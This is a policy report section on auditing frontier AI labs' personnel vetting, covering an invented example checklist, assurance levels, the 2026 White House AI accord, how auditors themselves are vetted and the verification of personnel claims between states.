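Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails. They suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring of things that change fast. In vetting, the list of people with access changes fast and needs automated monitoring, but a yearly review of interview quality is enough.

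The following checklist applies this idea to the invented lab, with invented results.

| What the auditor records | Result | When the finding lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that can copy the weights, compared with vetted custodians | 28 accounts, 25 custodians | When anyone gains access |
| Complete files in the two highest grades | 96 of 100; four lack referee interviews | After a year, or once ten posts have changed hands |
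| People working on provisional access | Six, one of them for seven months | When any end date passes |
| Candidates whom the vetting team refused, and refusals that executives overruled | Five of 140 refused; one overruled | After a year |
| Declared outside interests that the auditor compared with company registers | 100 declarations, two with omissions | After six months, or when training costs fall sharply |
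| Planted test cases that the lab caught | Seven of ten | When the procedure changes |
| Incidents, and who noticed them | Two, both reported by colleagues | After a year |
| People who lost access within a year of making a protected report | One; an outside reviewer agreed with the decision | After a year |

This lab has a procedure and mostly follows it. The three extra accounts are the most urgent problem, because vetting 25 custodians carefully achieves little if three other people can copy the weights. The lab can close those accounts the same day, but the four missing interviews may take a month.

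The overruled refusal needs an explanation, but an auditor would worry more about a lab that had never refused anyone, since that would suggest nobody was weighing the findings. The auditor also has to find out about protected reports without learning who made them, perhaps by giving the outside reviewer a list of people who lost access and getting back only the number who had made reports.

A second check six months later would be more informative than the first. If the number of accounts that can copy the weights had risen from 28 to 34, the auditor would know that access was spreading, even if the lab could justify each new account.

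### How deep an audit has to go

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Their audits would examine the whole company as well as its models and cover risks including information security, so staff vetting would fit within their scheme. Auditors could interview staff and read governance records. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

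Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess particular systems. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. An AAL-1 audit might establish that a vetting procedure exists, but an auditor would probably need AAL-2 to check that the company followed it.

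AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. That would be a great advance, but it wouldn't prove that the staff deserve trust, because a company can be completely honest about an employee who has deceived it.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. A rival would see only the public version, so it would have to rely on the auditor's reputation.

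### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

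- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process.

The accord set no dates, but the White House added some on 3 December after meeting with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their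 work.

None of the four layers mentions vetting staff. Under the December statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could argue that this includes personnel, because someone who can switch off the monitoring can defeat every control that depends on it. The argument is sound, but the accord doesn't oblige companies to accept it, so a company could meet every deadline without letting anyone from outside read its vetting files.

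The accord itself is also weak. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may do an assessment or what makes an assessor independent, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

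Legislators are starting to fill the gap in outside auditing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions Illinois's requirement for safety audits and new California laws on validating AI auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. How closely these auditors would examine vetting depends on standards that regulators have yet to write or apply.

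### Who vets the auditors

An auditor who reads vetting files learns which custodians are open to pressure. A foreign intelligence service might value that information more than anything an ordinary researcher knows. Auditors who test models may see the models' inner workings or records of dangerous capabilities. Both kinds of auditor are analysts as this report uses the term, and they need to be vetted at least as thoroughly as the staff they check.

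If the project vets outside evaluators itself, it can use the process to keep out its critics. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute that involved their dealings with outside evaluators, and a company in such a dispute is badly placed to judge which evaluators deserve trust. A project often won't need to reject critics through vetting, because it can hire other evaluators instead. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes, in which developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

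Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also see existing evaluators as too close to the AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, replied that the work had ended before Christiano joined the board and that METR takes no money from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit. A rule against all personal ties would exclude many people who know enough to do the work, so requiring auditors to disclose their ties and stand aside from particular cases seems more practical.

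*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for RUSI by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), deals with the security risks that evaluators bring. It identifies seven:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login details;
- access that persists when it should have ended.

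Several of these risks don't require a disloyal evaluator. The paper rates each risk for six types of access, from sending the model questions to inspecting its internals or training data. Under this approach, someone who only asks questions needs much lighter checks than someone who handles the weights.

Hurel and colleagues divide the protective measures between developers and evaluators. They want an evaluator to have only the access the test requires, for a fixed time, and to hold as little data as possible. Within the evaluator's team, they want only people who need the material to see it, and everyone to plan as if an intruder were already inside. An evaluation group of eight people would probably find some of this expensive. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and had support from Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get. It excludes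 government regulators, so its scheme doesn't cover an official who reads several companies' vetting files.

### Ways to limit the problem

A third body could vet the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the organisation that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. The accrediting body would need vetting too, but the danger falls with each layer. The custodians can copy the weights, the auditors can read the custodians' files, and the accrediting body needs to see only the auditors' files.

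The project should still have some say in who audits it, because it may know something about an auditor that the accrediting body doesn't. It could be allowed a limited number of objections. Suppose a scheme picks four auditors at random from an accredited pool of 12, three of whom have publicly criticised the lab. With no objections, the team has about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one critic. If the lab can remove two people from the pool without giving a reason, and removes two critics, the chance falls to 40 per cent. If the lab chooses the whole team, it can exclude all three critics.

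On-site inspection keeps the files in the building. Harack and colleagues cite Microsoft and Huawei, which have let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. The auditor brings no phone and leaves with only agreed notes. This prevents bulk copying, but the auditor can still remember that a custodian is deep in debt. Replacing names with numbers would help, although a few details may still identify someone in a group of 25.

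With a limited view, the auditor gets answers instead of files. Software could compare the list of accounts with the list of vetted people and report only the mismatches. The project could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its vetting records, a short string computed from the records that doesn't reveal their contents. When an auditor later picks 20 files, they can use the string to check whether anyone has altered those files since. The string can't show that the files were true to begin with, so someone still has to call a few referees to check what the files say.

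A lab could reasonably use all three methods, with software for the full list of accounts and on-site reading for the 100 most important files. None of them removes the financial pressure on an auditor who wants the lab's business next year. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers lose their own money if they misjudge a risk, so they would have a good reason to ask about the custodians. But the harm from a stolen model could exceed any insurer's capital and might be hard to trace to the theft, so insurance seems better as a supplement to audits than as a replacement.

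### Claims between states

A foreign government has more reason to doubt a project's claims, and the project has more reason to hide things from it. Harack and colleagues consider what one state could verify about another's personnel, including background checks, bans on second jobs, and limits on travel. They are pessimistic because a state could hand over all its paperwork and still control its staff through undisclosed loyalty tests and threats. Full disclosure would also be dangerous, since even the home addresses of important staff could help an enemy.

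Interviews have a similar weakness. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can interview nuclear staff a state has declared. But a state that is breaking an agreement can keep witnesses away from the inspectors, or give the secret work only to people who will lie for it. The better a government is at selecting loyal analysts, the less outsiders can rely on what those analysts say in interviews.

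Harack and colleagues also consider a whistleblower scheme. People who are certain to know the relevant facts would regularly travel to a neutral place, where each could safely report a violation. The scheme would combine many yes-or-no answers before passing them on, so that neither state could tell who had reported what. The home state could still hide the violation from this group, choose its members for loyalty or threaten their families. Harack and colleagues expect such schemes to work in open settings such as academic research, but not in secret government projects. Adding interviews would not help much in secret projects, because a loyal workforce defeats both methods.

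For the most sensitive material, Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors at a neutral site that both states control. An assessor would examine only what the inspected state had agreed to show, then report a single yes-or-no verdict. Because assessors will remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. The ban is a version of the rule against having the means, applied after access ends. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

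States would also argue over who the inspectors are. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency tells a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If the state refuses, the agency proposes someone else, and it can refer repeated refusals to its governing board. States can therefore veto individuals but not choose the team, though a determined state can abuse the veto. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The agency said this removed about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors there.

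Harack and colleagues conclude that states would do better to verify hardware. Listing everyone who might know a secret is extremely difficult, whereas advanced AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Hardware is also better evidence of a government's means to build a system, because a government that owns large data centres can build one whether or not its analysts could afford to do so themselves.
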